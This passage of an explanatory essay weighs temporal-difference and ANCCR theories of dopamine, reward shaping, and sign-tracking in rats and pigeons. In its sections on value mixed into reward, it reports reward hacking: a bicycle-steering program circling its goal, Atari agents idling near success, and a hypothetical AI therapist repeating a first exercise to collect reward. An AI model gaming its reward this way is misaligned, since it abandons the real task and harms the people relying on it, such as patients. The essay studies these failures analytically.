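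Its own experiments are harder to dismiss. Mice learned that each of two tones came before sugar half the time, and then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped licking for it. When sugar later returned, these mice relearned tone A within a few trials. Other mice went through the same sugar-free sessions, then spent several days hearing only tone B, still followed by sugar half the time. They relearned tone A much more slowly than tone B. A TD learner with a separate value for each tone cannot change its value for tone A on days without tone A. On the backward account, every drop of sugar that arrives without tone A weakens the link from sugar to tone A. A related experiment alternated rewarded trials of tone B with unrewarded trials of tone A, and suppressing dopamine neurons at the time of reward prevented the slow relearning.

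### Learning speed and missing rewards

A month later, the same laboratory published *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), in which mice heard a short tone and then received sugar. The mice began to lick at the tone after an average of 94 trials when trials were about 60 seconds apart, and after 8.8 when they were 600 seconds apart. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively. Spacing the trials ten times further apart therefore cut the number needed to about a tenth, so the total training time was about the same.

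The number of trials per day does not explain the difference, because mice that had only six trials a day at the shorter spacing learned no faster. When the tones stayed 60 seconds apart but sugar followed only half of them, the mice needed about half as many rewards to learn, so the time between rewards seems to matter more than the time between tones. With an hour between trials, however, the rule predicts learning after 1.3 trials, and the mice took 3.6.

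ANCCR predicts this proportionality because it updates its backward associations only at rewards, so when rewards are rarer, each must count for more if the animal is to weigh the same stretch of past experience. TD theory does not specify α. A TD model with a fixed α fitted the behaviour poorly. One whose α grew with the time between rewards came much closer to ANCCR, but it still needed more training time at longer spacings, and Burke and colleagues object that TD theory does not explain why α should grow. The spacing result therefore challenges the usual assumptions about α, but it provides little evidence about whether the neurons signal δ.

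Their data on missing rewards bear on δ more directly. In mice that received sugar half the time, the dopamine response to the tone appeared after about 25 trials without sugar, and the dip at the missing sugar appeared only after about 107. In the worked chain, the last waiting state gains value before the cue state does, so the dip should appear earlier in training than the burst at the tone. With Monte Carlo learning, all the states gain value at the same rate, so the two should appear together. No value of λ makes the burst appear first, as Burke and colleagues found.

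A small dip is harder to detect than a large burst, which might explain part of the gap. But the response to the tone had reached 95 per cent of its final size before the dip reached half of its final size, so the difference in size is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A TD learner could reproduce the order if it first treated the whole delay as one state, which gives a burst at the tone but no dip, and only later learned to distinguish moments within the delay. Burke and colleagues allow for such a modification, in which the animal learns the timing after the association. They add, correctly, that it does not fit a gradual movement of the error through the delay.

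### A circuit that takes differences

Naoshige Uchida, a senior author of both the Amo and the Qian papers, defends TD in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*. His main evidence is a virtual-reality experiment in which dopamine rose briefly when his group suddenly moved a mouse closer to a reward location, and fell when they moved it further away. γV(s′) − V(s) should change in the same way when value jumps. Jeong and colleagues claimed that ANCCR reproduced the result, but Uchida writes that their code's output does not match it. He also grants that Jeong and colleagues' data pose a real challenge to TD models, which may be unable to meet some of it.

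His laboratory has since looked for the subtraction in the brain's wiring. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, first replaced water with a laser that stimulated dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens. After an odour had repeatedly preceded this stimulation, dopamine rose at the odour and dipped when the stimulation failed to follow. These changes were real but small, about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water. The odour also came to evoke stronger activity in D1 neurons, one of the two main types of striatal neuron, and this activity continued through the trial, as a value signal would.

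The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice, using seven patterns of light. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped, and a pattern that started strongly and tapered off produced a large rise followed by a long dip. During steady stimulation, dopamine settled slightly below its resting level. A pure rate of change would be zero there, but the TD error for a constant value is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is below 1. From the size of this effect, they estimated γ at 0.53 per second. One behavioural experiment had given 0.56 and another about 0.9.

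This is good evidence that the circuit turns something like value into something like δ, and ANCCR has no obvious counterpart to this conversion. It doesn't show how the brain learns the values, because a circuit that subtracted a Monte Carlo learner's values would also produce a burst at the cue.

The two laboratories behind most of this dispute, one at Harvard and one in San Francisco, both find that the dopamine response transfers to the cue. Researchers still dispute whether it moves there gradually and whether TD is the algorithm behind it. An argument about what trained animals come to want can therefore start from the transfer, at least in the tasks and brain regions where researchers have found it, but it should not depend on the response moving gradually to earlier and earlier signs of reward. A burst marks a rise in expected reward in TD and an event whose causes are worth learning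 in ANCCR, but neither theory treats it as a measure of how much the animal wants the cue.

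## Whether a TD agent seeks a cue that has high value

Someone who has watched the prediction error move from the juice to the tone might reason as follows:

1. After training, the positive error comes at the cue and no longer at the reward.
2. An actor strengthens any action that a positive error follows.
3. It therefore strengthens actions that produce the cue.
4. So the agent ends up pursuing the cue and not the reward.

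The reasoning is sound as far as the strengthening of actions that produce the cue, but the conclusion about what the agent pursues does not follow. This is easiest to see if we assume that the learner has a separate value for each state and has trained for long enough to make those values accurate. (A network that computes many values from shared weights may never get that far.)

### How a cue strengthens actions

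*Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) splits the TD error into primary reinforcement, which is the reward r, and secondary reinforcement, which is the change in prediction, γV(s′) − V(s). The actor receives only their sum. An unpredicted drop of juice and a tone that raises the prediction by one drop both give an error of 1, so they strengthen the preceding action equally.

This allows an actor to learn a whole sequence of actions when only the last one is rewarded. For example, a monkey may have to reach for food, pick it up and bring it to its mouth. On the first successful trial, the only error comes when the monkey tastes the food, and that error strengthens only the final movement. As value then spreads back through the earlier states, entering each one produces a positive error, which strengthens the movement that led there.

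The psychologist Clark Hull proposed a similar process in 1943 to explain how animals learn when a reward comes long after the action that earned it. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes supporting experiments, in which a long delay impaired learning less when other events regularly occurred during the delay and could become cues for the reward.

The actor strengthens an action that produces a high-value cue, even when no reward follows, because δ is computed only one step ahead. This effect is called conditioned reinforcement. Rats will work for a cue alone, and Sutton and Barto give money as the human example, since its worth comes entirely from what it leads us to expect.

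However, the positive error does not last. The actor changes its behaviour to keep δ as high as possible, but the critic uses the same δ to change its predictions and bring δ to 0. Once an agent can reliably produce the tone by pulling a chain, its critic values the moment before the pull almost as highly as the tone, so the tone brings almost no error. The agent keeps pulling the chain because nothing has weakened its tendency to do so. Where the error occurs is therefore a poor guide to what maintains a trained agent's behaviour.

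### Choosing between the cue and the reward

Suppose the agent can choose between two doors. One gives a drop of juice at once. The other starts the tone, and the same amount of juice follows after the usual delay. With γ at 0.9, the cue state in the three-state chain is worth 0.81, so the door to the tone is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729, while the door to the juice is worth 1. In general, a reward r is worth r if it comes now, and γᵏr if the agent chooses a cue that delays it by k steps.

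If the agent picks each door half the time, the value of the room settles at 0.8645, the average of 1 for the juice door and 0.729 for the tone door. Choosing juice then produces an error of 1 − 0.8645, or about +0.14, and choosing the tone produces an error of 0.729 − 0.8645, or about −0.14. The actor therefore strengthens the choice of juice and weakens the choice of the tone. As the agent comes to choose juice every time, the room's value rises to 1 and the error at the tone door falls to −0.27. The same tone would produce a large positive error if it sounded without warning, but here the error is negative because the agent could have had juice.

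With γ at 1, the two doors have the same value and the agent has no preference, which is also true of an agent that maximises total reward. With discounting, if two drops followed the tone, its door would have a value of 1.458 and the agent would choose it, but the extra juice makes that the better choice anyway. With accurate values, the agent never gives up a larger discounted reward to get a cue.

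When the values are accurate, the average TD error after an action equals the expected return from that action minus the value of the state in which the agent took it. An actor that favours actions with higher errors therefore favours actions with higher returns. Barto, borrowing terms from Paul Werbos, says the actor learns tactically, from immediate consequences alone, but serves a strategic objective because the critic's predictions account for later rewards.

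### Why the errors cancel

As noted earlier, the discounted errors over an episode add up to the return minus the starting value, which gives another reason to doubt that the agent pursues the cue. To see why they do, take an episode of three steps that starts in s₀, passes through s₁ and s₂, and ends:

δ₁ = r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)

γδ₂ = γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)

γ²δ₃ = γ²r₃ + 0 − γ²V(s₂)

The 0 in the last line is the value of the end of the episode, when no more reward can come. When we add the three lines, the γV(s₁) terms cancel and so do the γ²V(s₂) terms, which leaves r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ − V(s₀), or G − V(s₀). The same cancellation works for an episode of any length.

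Suppose the tone sounds unexpectedly, from a starting state worth 0, and the juice doesn't arrive. With γ at 0.9, the error is +0.729 at the tone, 0 during the wait, and −1 when the juice is due. The last error comes three steps after the first, so its discounted value is 0.9³ × (−1), or −0.729, and the discounted errors add up to 0. If the juice had arrived, the last error would have been 0 and the total 0.729, which is the discounted value of the juice.

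The identity assumes fixed values, although Sutton and Barto point out that it may hold approximately when the learning rate is small. For one-step TD with a table, it is often exact even while the agent learns. Each update changes only the value of the state the agent has just left, so the values still cancel unless the agent stays in the same state for two steps in a row.

The same cancellation matters in reward shaping, where programmers add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. The danger is that the agent may pursue the extra rewards at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this. The programmer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and on each step gives the agent an extra reward of:

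F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, these extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is 0 at the end. The agent's actions don't affect this sum, so the best policy for the shaped rewards is also the best for the original ones. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, only extra rewards of this form guarantee that the best policy stays the same. When γ is 1, the result requires an end state that every policy eventually reaches, a condition Klassen (2016) covers in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all changes to a reward function that leave the best policies unchanged.

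If we use the learner's current values as the potential, then r + F is the TD error. This theorem therefore includes, as a special case, the earlier point that maximising TD error is equivalent to maximising return while the values are fixed.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to the height of a landscape. A walker who goes round in a circle ends at their starting height, and an agent that goes round a loop of states likewise gains nothing from the shaping. With other kinds of shaping reward, an agent can gain reward by going round a loop. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall a program from 1998 that learned to steer a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal, collecting reward repeatedly without arriving.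 A potential-based reward would have penalised it whenever it moved away.

Wiewiora also proved that shaping has the same effect as a particular set of starting values in Q-learning, a TD method that estimates the return from each action in each state. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards based on Φ, and another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. Given the same experiences, the two make the same updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates within a state, as in nearly all methods.

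A high value for the tone therefore works like an initial guess that reward lies in that direction. The guess affects where the agent looks first and can save or waste a lot of time, but experience can correct it. If the programmer instead gave the agent a point of reward each time the tone sounded, experience would never make the tone worthless.

### A button that plays the tone

An actor learns from errors as they occur, without first adding them up over the episode. In the one-step version, it adjusts each action using only the next error, so a later error may adjust a different action. This makes no difference while the values are accurate, but it can matter a great deal when the situation has changed and the values are still out of date.

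Suppose an agent has learned that a tone predicts juice, and so gives the tone a value of 1. We then stop the juice and put the agent in a room with a button that plays the tone. In each trial, the agent starts in the room and presses the button, the tone sounds, and the trial ends without juice. Let γ be 1 and the critic's learning rate be 0.1, and for now hold the value of the room at 0.

The first press takes the agent from a state worth 0 to one worth 1, so the error is 1 and the actor strengthens pressing. When the trial ends without juice, the error is −1, and the tone's value falls to 0.9. The second press therefore produces an error of 0.9, and the third an error of 0.81. The errors for all the presses add up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so they strengthen pressing as much as ten unexpected drops of juice would, although the agent gets none. This total equals the tone's starting value divided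 by the critic's learning rate, so it is larger when the critic learns more slowly.

The negative errors also add up to 10, so the errors on each trial cancel exactly, as the identity requires. But they occur after the press, while the tone is playing, so the one-step actor applies them to whatever the agent does then. If the agent used to go to the juice spout when it heard the tone, the actor makes it less likely to do so. For a while, then, we might see an agent that keeps playing the tone but goes to the spout less and less often. It would do this because its learning rule had assigned the negative errors to the wrong action, though an observer could easily conclude that it wanted the tone for itself.

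An actor with eligibility traces also assigns some of the negative error to the press. With λ at 0.95, a press gains 1 from the tone and loses 0.95 on the next step, so the total over all presses is 0.5 instead of 10. With λ at 1, the actor assigns the whole negative error to the press, and the net gain from pressing is zero.

The fixed value of the room is the other artificial feature of this example. A critic would normally learn that the room leads to the tone and raise its value, and the tone would then be less of a surprise. The table compares the errors with and without this learning:

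| Press | Tone's value before the press | Error if the room stays at 0 | Room's value if it learns | Error if the room learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 0.486 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.285 | −0.150 |
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.071 | −0.055 |

When the agent learns the room's value, the tenth press produces no error and every later press produces a negative one, because the room's value reflects what the tone used to be worth and the tone is now worth less. The errors from the first nine presses total 3.87, and the later errors eventually cancel them. This is because each press changes the room's value by a tenth of its error, and that value starts and ends at 0. With a simple actor that strengthens an action in proportion to its error, pressing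 ends exactly as strong as it began.

The room's value rises and then falls because the agent updates it towards the tone's value, which is falling. Sutton and Barto show the same pattern in a simulation of second-order conditioning.

A negative error does not by itself mean that the agent will stop pressing. If the room contains nothing else of interest, pressing and not pressing both return 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. But if a spout in the room offers half a drop of juice, the error for drinking exceeds the error for pressing by 0.5 minus the tone's value, whatever the room is worth. From the eighth press, the tone is worth less than 0.5, so drinking has the higher error. If the agent then drinks on most trials, the room's value approaches 0.5, and each further press loses the agent nearly that much. The agent may still press for some time, because its earlier presses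 have made pressing a strong habit, but learning now steadily weakens that habit.

The tone would keep some value if juice still followed it elsewhere. Experimenters sustain conditioned reinforcement in animals this way, by mixing in occasional trials in which the original reward follows the cue. Suppose half of the tones come from the button and half come before juice, and the agent has only one value for "the tone is on". That value settles around 0.5, so the agent presses the button instead of taking 0.3 of a drop from the spout. It gives up juice for a tone that never leads to juice when the button produces it. This case breaks the assumption that each state has its own accurate value, because the tone's value is an average over two different situations. The mistake is also partly self-limiting, since more pressing means that juice follows a smaller share of the tones, which lowers the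 tone's value.

If we switch off all learning after the agent has acquired the habit, as in a trained network with frozen weights, the agent never stops pressing, because neither the critic's value for the tone nor the actor's policy can change. If we freeze only the critic, the tone's value stays at 1 and the room's stays at 0. Every press then produces a prediction error of 1, so a one-step actor would keep strengthening the habit without limit. In both cases, the agent keeps pressing because it cannot learn that the tone has stopped predicting juice, so we do not need to suppose that the tone has replaced juice as its goal.

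### When value becomes the reward

The tone strengthens button-pressing only temporarily, because it has a high value but brings no reward. The effect could last if someone added the tone's value to the reward function. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding an agent for subgoals. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Sutton and Barto recommend building knowledge about subgoals into the agent's initial policy or initial values instead. Wiewiora's result suggests that this knowledge can then guide the agent without changing its goal.

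Marklund and colleagues show how badly an agent can perform when its reward function mixes reward with value. In their three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it chooses to move, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to a goal state, where the reward is a large number M. After the goal it returns to the common state. Performance is measured by the long-run average reward per step. The best policy is to always move, and the worst is to reach the intermediate state and stay there, for an average of −1.

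With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves earns about 0.97 per step. Because this task never ends, Marklund and colleagues define the value of a state as the total reward expected from there beyond the long-run average. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the intermediate state is worth about 97 and the goal about 99. The intermediate state has the lowest reward of the three but nearly the highest value, because it is one step from the goal.

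Suppose the agent's reward function is 95 per cent true reward and 5 per cent value. The intermediate state then gives 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9, for every step the agent stays there. If the agent moves on, it collects nearly 100 at the goal but must then spend about 100 steps in the common state, so it averages only about 1 per step. It earns more of this mixed reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, although its true average reward there is −1. With these numbers, just over 2 per cent value is enough to cause this.

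Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this example. For any minimum share of value, however small, every policy that is best for the mixed reward function earns the worst possible true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Because M and ε are chosen to fit the size of the error, the theorem does not imply that a slight mixture is disastrous in every task. They expect trouble where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and where the agent can easily remain in states with high value but low reward.

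If the reward function includes V(s) itself, the agent receives that value again on every step it stays in the state. Potential-based shaping guides the agent without this repeated reward, because it rewards a rise in potential and penalises a fall. Staying in one state therefore adds (γ − 1)Φ(s) to the reward, which is never positive if the potential is positive.

Marklund and colleagues cite a related 2024 result by Bradley Knox and others about the advantage of an action, which is the expected return from the action minus the value of the state. If the reward function is exactly the advantage under the best policy, the best policies stay the same. With accurate values, the advantage is also the average TD error after the action. An agent can therefore safely use the advantage, but not the value, as its reward. But Knox and others found that agents often did poorly when the learned reward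 only approximated the advantage.

### How people's choices can produce the mixture

Value can enter the reward without the designer intending it. Many systems learn their reward function from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people judge each clip by the total reward within it, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. They are likely to prefer a clip in which the agent stops just short of a goal to one in which it wanders off, even though neither contains any reward.

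Marklund and colleagues model this by supposing that a person adds the value of the clip's last state to the rewards that come before it. If two clips start in the same state s₀ and last one step, one ending in a and the other in b, the reward at s₀ is the same for both, so the person's preference depends only on V(a) − V(b). The learning method models that preference as depending on r̂(a) − r̂(b), where r̂ is the learned reward function. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the best fit makes these two differences equal for every pair of states. The learned reward is then the value function plus a constant.

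In the three-state example, an agent that is optimal for this learned reward always gets stuck in the intermediate state if M exceeds a modest threshold, which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. The earlier theorem required extreme numbers only because it allowed the share of value to be tiny. With longer clips, the method learns a blend of reward and value.

The proof depends on an idealised model of human choice, but there is some evidence that similar things happen in practice. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a learned reward function that rewarded being close to success. They consider it a different kind of error from one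 in *Private Eye*, where the agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window and sometimes jumped and missed. There the learned reward function seems to have rewarded almost catching the suspect.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the usual treatment, a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer periods. A reward function learned from therapists' choices might give reward for each short success, and a cured patient would no longer produce any. The AI could then get the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely.

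In all these cases, the fault lies in the agent's reward function, which makes them examples of reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralisation. A Monte Carlo learner with the same reward function would make the same mistake.

A TD agent that received the true reward in the three-state example would also learn that the intermediate state is worth 97 more than the common one, but it would still leave the intermediate state at the first opportunity. Staying reduces its reward by 1 and brings it no closer to the goal, while moving leads to a state worth about 2 more.

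## Animals that approach the cue instead of the food

A TD learner with accurate values never gives up reward to pursue a cue, but some animals do. The clearest cases come from experiments where the cue is an object the animal can approach and the food arrives elsewhere.

A rat sits in a chamber with a food tray in one wall and a retractable lever beside the tray. The lever slides out, lit up, for eight seconds. It then withdraws, and a pellet drops into the tray whatever the rat has done. Within a few days, some rats start sign-tracking. They run to the lever whenever it appears, sniff, press or bite it until it withdraws, and then go to the tray to eat. Others start goal-tracking, which means they go straight to the tray when the lever appears and search it, although no food is due for several seconds.

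Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) pooled data from 1,878 rats in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*. They scored each rat from −1 (responded only to the food tray) to +1 (responded only to the lever) by averaging three measures: how often it touched each object, on how many trials it did so, and how quickly. After five days of training, 35 per cent of the rats scored at least 0.5 and counted as sign-trackers, 30 per cent scored −0.5 or lower and counted as goal-trackers, and the rest did some of both. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Both groups learned at similar rates, and rats that received levers and pellets at unrelated times learned neither response. Sign-tracking also requires a cue that the rat can approach, since sounds evoke only goal-tracking.

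### Dopamine in the two kinds of rat

In most animals, a cue becomes a good predictor and becomes attractive at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change dopamine supports. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, separated the two changes by comparing rats that sign-track with rats that goal-track. Most of the rats came from two lines, bred over about twenty generations for high or low activity in an unfamiliar place. Rats from the active line reliably sign-track, while those from the quiet line reliably goal-track.

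Ten rats from each line had twelve sessions of 25 trials. The active rats' approach to the lever and the quiet rats' approach to the tray showed no significant difference in how fast they developed. The difference was fairly close to significance for the number of contacts (p = 0.08) but not for the speed of approach (p = 0.34).

A day later, the researchers tested whether the rats would work for the lever alone. They placed it between two holes. A nose-poke into one hole brought the lever out for two seconds, a poke into the other did nothing, and no food came either way. Both lines, sign-trackers and goal-trackers, poked the working hole more than the other one, and more than rats of the same line for which lever and food had been unrelated. The effect was larger in the sign-trackers (p = 0.04), so the lever was a stronger conditioned reinforcer for them.

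The researchers then measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six daily sessions, in five rats from each line. In the sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew and the response to the pellet shrank, as TD learning predicts. In the goal-trackers, neither response changed reliably, and the pellet still evoked dopamine at the end of training. Ordinary outbred rats (six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers) showed the same two patterns. Some had four more sessions, and the difference remained.

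These groups are small, but other recordings support the same conclusion. According to *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, accumbens neurons' response to reward fell during the first training session in rats that later became sign-trackers, but not in those that became goal-trackers. The neurons' response to the cue had hardly changed in either group by then.

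A goal-tracker that heads for the tray when the lever appears has evidently learned that the lever predicts food. If dopamine in the accumbens signalled its prediction error, the dopamine response to the pellet should have faded. Flagel and colleagues note that an error signal might have occurred in a region they did not record from, but they also tested whether goal-trackers need dopamine at all.

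An hour before each of the first seven sessions, rats received either salt water or flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors throughout the brain. The drug suppressed both kinds of approach, but rats that moved less under the drug might still have been learning, so every rat received salt water before session 8. In that session, the 16 goal-trackers trained on the drug went to the tray as readily as the 10 trained without it. The 22 sign-trackers trained on the drug still approached the lever far less than the 10 trained without it, and they had not become goal-trackers.

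The drug-free test in session 8 matters because flupenthixol also affects movement. When the researchers gave the drug to rats that were already trained, both responses declined, but so did pokes into a hole unrelated to the task, so they interpret that result cautiously. The session 8 result is harder to explain by impaired movement, or by lack of practice, since the goal-trackers had not practised much on the drug either. Flupenthixol may leave some dopamine signalling intact, so it is safest to conclude only what the researchers do, that learning to goal-track does not require intact dopamine transmission.

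This is the best animal evidence that the transfer of the dopamine response to the cue is linked to pursuit of the cue. Rats whose dopamine response moved to the lever approached the lever, and blocking dopamine prevented them from learning to do so. Other rats, trained with the same levers, pellets and schedule, learned that the lever predicted food without this transfer, and they went to where the food would be. Nobody could have predicted from the training alone which behaviour a given rat would develop.

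### When approaching the cue costs food

A rat loses no food by approaching the lever in this procedure, because the pellet arrives anyway. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, found that rats with a stronger tendency to sign-track collected their reward as reliably as the others. On average, both groups reached it about 0.6 seconds after the lever withdrew. To test whether an animal will give up food to approach a cue, an experimenter has to use a procedure in which approaching the cue means getting less food.

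If a key on the wall regularly lights up for several seconds before grain appears, pigeons begin to peck the key, even though the grain does not depend on pecking. In *Auto-maintenance in the pigeon*, Williams and Williams (1969) changed the rule so that a peck turned off the key light and cancelled the grain, which is called an omission schedule. The pigeons went on pecking, although they would have eaten on every trial if they had not pecked.

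One possible explanation for the pecking was conditioned reinforcement. On trials without a peck, the key went dark just as the grain arrived, so the darkening might have become rewarding. A peck darkened the key immediately. Schwartz (1972), in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, removed this possibility by leaving the key lit until the pigeon's access to the grain had ended. For two of his four pigeons, pecks also no longer turned off the key. All four kept pecking, on 47 to 66 per cent of trials, and lost the grain on those trials.

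An actor that learns from TD errors should not behave like this. Suppose the grain is worth 1 and a pigeon pecks on half of its trials, so that the lit key has a value of 0.5. A peck leads to no grain and an error of −0.5, while holding back leads to grain and an error of +0.5. The bird should learn from both errors to hold back. The usual explanation is that pecking is a Pavlovian response, which the cue's value evokes directly, regardless of the consequences.

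A simple model, in which the probability of a peck equals the key's current value, shows how such a response could persist. If the bird pecked on every trial, it would never get grain, so the key would lose its value and pecking would decline. The bird would then get grain again, which would restore the key's value. These effects balance when the bird pecks on about half of the trials. Schwartz mentions that pecking rose and fell in the original experiment. On this account, the pigeon loses food by approaching the cue, but it keeps approaching only because food still follows the cue on trials when it does not peck.

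Later work disputes how persistent the pecking is. *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* reports that 17 to 27 sessions on an omission schedule virtually eliminated pecking in twelve pigeons, leaving an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. A single peck is enough to lose the grain, so birds that peck at a low rate can still forfeit a lot of food. The rate is also not directly comparable with Schwartz's percentages. Even so, these birds learned a good deal more from the omission schedule than the earlier experiments suggest.

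Rats also adapt, at least in part. In Chang and Smith (2016), *An omission procedure reorganizes the microstructure of sign-tracking while preserving incentive salience*, rats soon pressed the lever much less once contact with it cancelled the food. But after examining the rats' finer movements, the researchers concluded that the lever still attracted the rats and that the form of their response had changed. Townsend and Smith (2025), in *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, warn more generally that automatic counts of lever movements may not suit every experiment, because rats respond to a lever in many ways.

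### When the food loses its appeal

Researchers can also test what an animal is pursuing by making the reward unappealing and seeing whether the animal still responds to the cue. Morrison and colleagues trained 48 rats with a lever that came before drops of sugar solution. Half of the rats then drank the solution in their home cages and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other half had the solution and the injection on separate days. Many rats in the first group later refused the solution altogether.

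Before that, all the rats had a test session in which the lever appeared but no sugar followed. The rats had not seen the lever since the illness, so any change in their response had to come from what they remembered about the sugar. In the group with the aversion, lever-pressing rose and visits to the tray tended to fall. Nearly all of this change came from the half of the group that had sign-tracked less during training. In the other half, neither response changed significantly.

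Few of these rats were sign-trackers by the usual standard. All of them visited the tray to some degree, and the researchers had divided them at the median score of −0.466, which is well on the goal-tracking side. The half with the stronger tendency to sign-track also kept visiting the tray after the sugar had lost its appeal. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the tray itself may have become an attractive cue for these rats. If so, we cannot use where a rat goes to tell whether it is thinking of the food.

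A similar result appears when rats are trained without a lever. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* trained rats with a light that came before food, devalued the food by pairing it with illness, and only afterwards used a lever test to identify the sign-trackers. The rats later identified as sign-trackers had learned to avoid the food just as well as the others, but they still went to the food cup when the light came on.

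A TD learner would behave the same way without its goal changing from sugar to the lever. Illness would lower the value of tasting sugar, but the lever would keep its old value until it again led to sugar. The rats may therefore have been acting on outdated information about the lever, rather than wanting it in place of sugar.

The finding also depends on how the experimenter devalues the food. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) let 48 rats eat their fill of either the training pellets or ordinary chow before a test. After five training sessions, goal-trackers responded less when they were full of the training pellets, but sign-trackers did not. After 17 sessions, sign-trackers also responded less, spending less time on the lever. But when the researchers devalued the food with illness instead, in another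 38 rats trained for 17 sessions, sign-trackers did not respond less.

Keefer and colleagues attribute the difference to how much inference each test requires. A rat that has just filled up on pellets is in a different state when it sees the lever, and needs little or no inference to respond less, whereas a rat that fell ill in its home cage has to apply what it learned there in another place on another day. They also cite two studies, by Cleland and Davey and by Derman and colleagues, in which lever-directed behaviour was sensitive to devaluation, so resistance to devaluation is not a fixed property of sign-tracking. The goal-trackers in the first experiment stayed sensitive throughout, even though they spent more and more time at the lever as training went on.

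### What makes the lever attractive

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of incentive salience holds that dopamine makes a cue "wanted". A cue that is wanted in this technical sense attracts the animal, makes the animal willing to work for it, and spurs the animal to seek the reward. None of this requires a conscious desire or a plan. Meyer and colleagues argue that a cue can predict food without acquiring these properties, as seems to happen in goal-trackers.

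*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews the evidence for this theory. Changing dopamine release alters how readily animals approach a cue, but not how much they appear to enjoy the reward. An artificial increase in dopamine can also make animals intensely want a strongly aversive cue at once, with no new learning. A value stored from past errors cannot explain this by itself, because it changes only when a new error corrects it. The animal's present state must also affect how strongly the stored value drives behaviour.

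This does not rule out prediction errors. Heck and colleagues describe combined accounts in which dopamine errors give the cue its incentive salience, but only in animals that rely on model-free learning. A model-free learner, such as the TD learners described so far, stores a value for the cue. A model-based learner stores what tends to follow what and how good each outcome is, then works out the cue's value when it needs it. If it discovers that the sugar is bad, it can lower its estimate for the lever immediately. On these accounts, sign-trackers would be mainly model-free and goal-trackers mainly model-based.

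The division explains much of the rat evidence, including the goal-trackers' sensitivity to devaluation and their ability to learn while on flupenthixol. It fits less well with the laser experiments that tested which events rats link together. Those experiments suggest that dopamine also contributes to model-based learning.

Schad, Rapp and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociating neural learning signals in human sign- and goal-trackers*, looked for the same division in 129 men. In each of 80 trials, a tone sounded and a pattern appeared on one side of a screen. After three seconds the screen went blank, and then a picture on the other side showed a win or loss of up to two euros. Each pattern always led to the same outcome. The researchers recorded where the men looked during the last second of the pattern. They defined sign-trackers as the third of the men (43) whose gaze was most drawn to patterns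 that predicted more money, and goal-trackers as the third whose gaze was most drawn to the place where the money would appear.

Brain scans showed a reward prediction error signal in the nucleus accumbens of the sign-trackers, but no detectable one in the goal-trackers. The goal-trackers had a stronger signal in part of the parietal cortex for state prediction error, which measures how unexpected an event is, regardless of its value. Both groups had learned the values well. When the men chose between two patterns, sign-trackers picked the better one 95 per cent of the time and goal-trackers 98 per cent.

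The two groups were the ends of a continuous range, and they overlapped in how they learned. State prediction errors appeared in both, and a model of the sign-trackers' gaze gave roughly equal weight to stored value and to uncertainty about what would come next. The scans measured blood oxygen, so the link to dopamine is inferred from animal work. The study supports a difference in learning between the two groups, but it provides no evidence that people will give up a reward for its cue, because looking at a pattern did not cost participants any money.

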